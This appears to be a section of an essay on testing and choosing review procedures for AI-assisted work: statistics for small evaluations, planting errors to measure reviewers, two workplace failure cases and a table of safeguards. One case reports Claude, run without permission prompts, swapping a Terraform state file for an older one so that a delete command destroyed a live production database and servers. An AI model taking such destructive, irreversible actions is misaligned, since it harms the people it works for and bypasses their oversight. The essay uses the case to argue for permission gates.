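An offline test is faster because the team can choose cases where errors are frequent. According to *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, a table from the MRC CBU in Cambridge, detecting a fall in the error rate from 50% to 20% takes 40 cases per group. Testing the same cases with and without the procedure usually reduces the number further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) shows that, on a test of 164 questions, averaging repeated runs can cut the uncertainty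 of such a paired comparison from about four percentage points to one or two.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends McNemar's test for paired pass/fail results. The test uses only the cases whose result changed. Suppose a procedure corrects 12 of 40 cases and spoils two. If the procedure had no real effect, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time. If it corrects six and spoils two, that probability is 29%, so the team has learned little about whether the procedure works.

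The common mistake is to treat related results as independent. Five runs of one case, or two matched versions of it, still count as one case when estimating uncertainty. Miller found that accounting for related questions could make the uncertainty more than three times as large. Even on a few thousand questions, a two-point gap is often small enough to be due to chance, according to *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such comparisons.

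Forty cases can show that a procedure catches many errors, but they are too few to show that it rarely spoils right answers. With the invented figures above, the check must spoil fewer than about 2.1% of right answers to do any good. Even if it spoils none of 40 right answers, the true rate could still be about 7%. Being 95% confident that the rate is below 2.1% would require testing about 143 right answers and finding none spoiled. Most past work is sound, so the extra right answers should be the easiest cases to find.

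A team can also estimate d by planting errors. A colleague can alter a recommendation so that it ignores the certificate, then see whether the reviewer notices. With 50 such errors, the team can get an estimate in days instead of years. But people tend to plant errors they can easily imagine, and reviewers who know about the exercise may look harder. Genuine mistakes can also be harder to catch, as Tsui's experiments suggested. It is therefore best to treat the catch rate for planted errors as optimistic until the team has compared it with results on real past failures. Anyone who plants errors in live work also needs a reliable way to remove them before the work leaves the office.

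### Two failures at work

Reports of workplace mistakes often don't establish whether the model misread the task or got a fact wrong. In two first-hand accounts, the cause was clearly a false premise.

In *Make no assumptions*, an engineering leader describes asking an agent how the company's technical incidents were changing over time. The analysis showed fewer data-related incidents than the writer expected. The writer compared it with discussions in Slack and found that the incident tool had returned only incidents tagged with a team when the alert went off, which left out about half of the relevant ones. The agent had analysed the records correctly, but they were incomplete, and the company could have started a project to solve a problem it didn't have.

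The writer noticed because the result conflicted with an expectation formed beforehand, which gives some support to having reviewers write down what they expect. The account also recommends that people review work they produce with a model before passing it to a colleague. Its title is harder to follow literally. The writer admits that inspecting everything is exhausting, and the formula above adds c for every sound answer questioned. Checking a short list of the assumptions that could reverse the conclusion is more realistic.

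In the second failure, Claude deleted the database, network and servers of DataTalks.Club's live course platform. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course provider, was using Claude with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and lists the resources it manages in a state file. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he recounts letting Claude run a command to delete everything on that list because he believed it contained only newly created resources. He hadn't noticed that Claude had unpacked an archive and replaced the current state file with an older one, which described the live system.

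Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with Grigorev, describes a series of decisions that each seemed reasonable, including running the agent in a mode that skips permission requests. Asking the agent whether the delete command was correct might not have helped, because it was a proper way to delete the listed resources. A more useful instruction would have been "Before deleting anything, list every resource by name and mark those that existed before today." Grigorev could then have compared that list with the resources he meant to remove. This suggestion is based on one incident, and it works only if the agent has to stop until a person has read the list.

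### Matching procedures to kinds of work

Higher stakes justify more checking, but they don't justify a check that spoils more answers than it corrects. Reversibility also matters, because an error that someone can soon undo usually does less harm. The third consideration is whether something other than another opinion can test the answer. Software is easy to test this way, but Anthropic notes that experts may disagree about whether a piece of research is complete.

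The combinations below are recommendations based on the evidence in the earlier sections, and nobody has tested them as a set.

| Kind of work | If it is wrong | How to test it | Suggested procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal summary or first draft | Someone edits it | Read it against its purpose | State the purpose and reader in the prompt, with no separate review |
| Spreadsheet or program | Usually reversible before release | Run it on known cases | Confirm the objective, then run tests that include an unusual case |
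| Supplier or investment recommendation | Costly to reverse | Check the deciding documents | List the conditions, have a person settle the unknowns, and accept only objections with evidence |
| Agent that deletes data, pays money or sends messages | Often irreversible | Inspect the list of proposed actions | Require permission, a named list of what will change, and a backup where possible |
| Medical, legal or safety advice | May cause serious harm | Often only partly testable in time | Ask for missing facts, question doubtful premises, and have a professional note their expectations before reading the answer |

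A job can belong in more than one row. An agent that drafts a supplier comparison needs little supervision while it collects prices, since the buyer can correct the comparison. If the same agent can also place the order, the software should block the order until the purchasing manager has signed it.

Departments with little time should start with work where framing errors have already caused serious problems. They can add one procedure, save the answers from before and after it, and drop it if it mostly produces objections that nobody can support. Routine summaries that a knowledgeable colleague reads anyway may not need an additional check.
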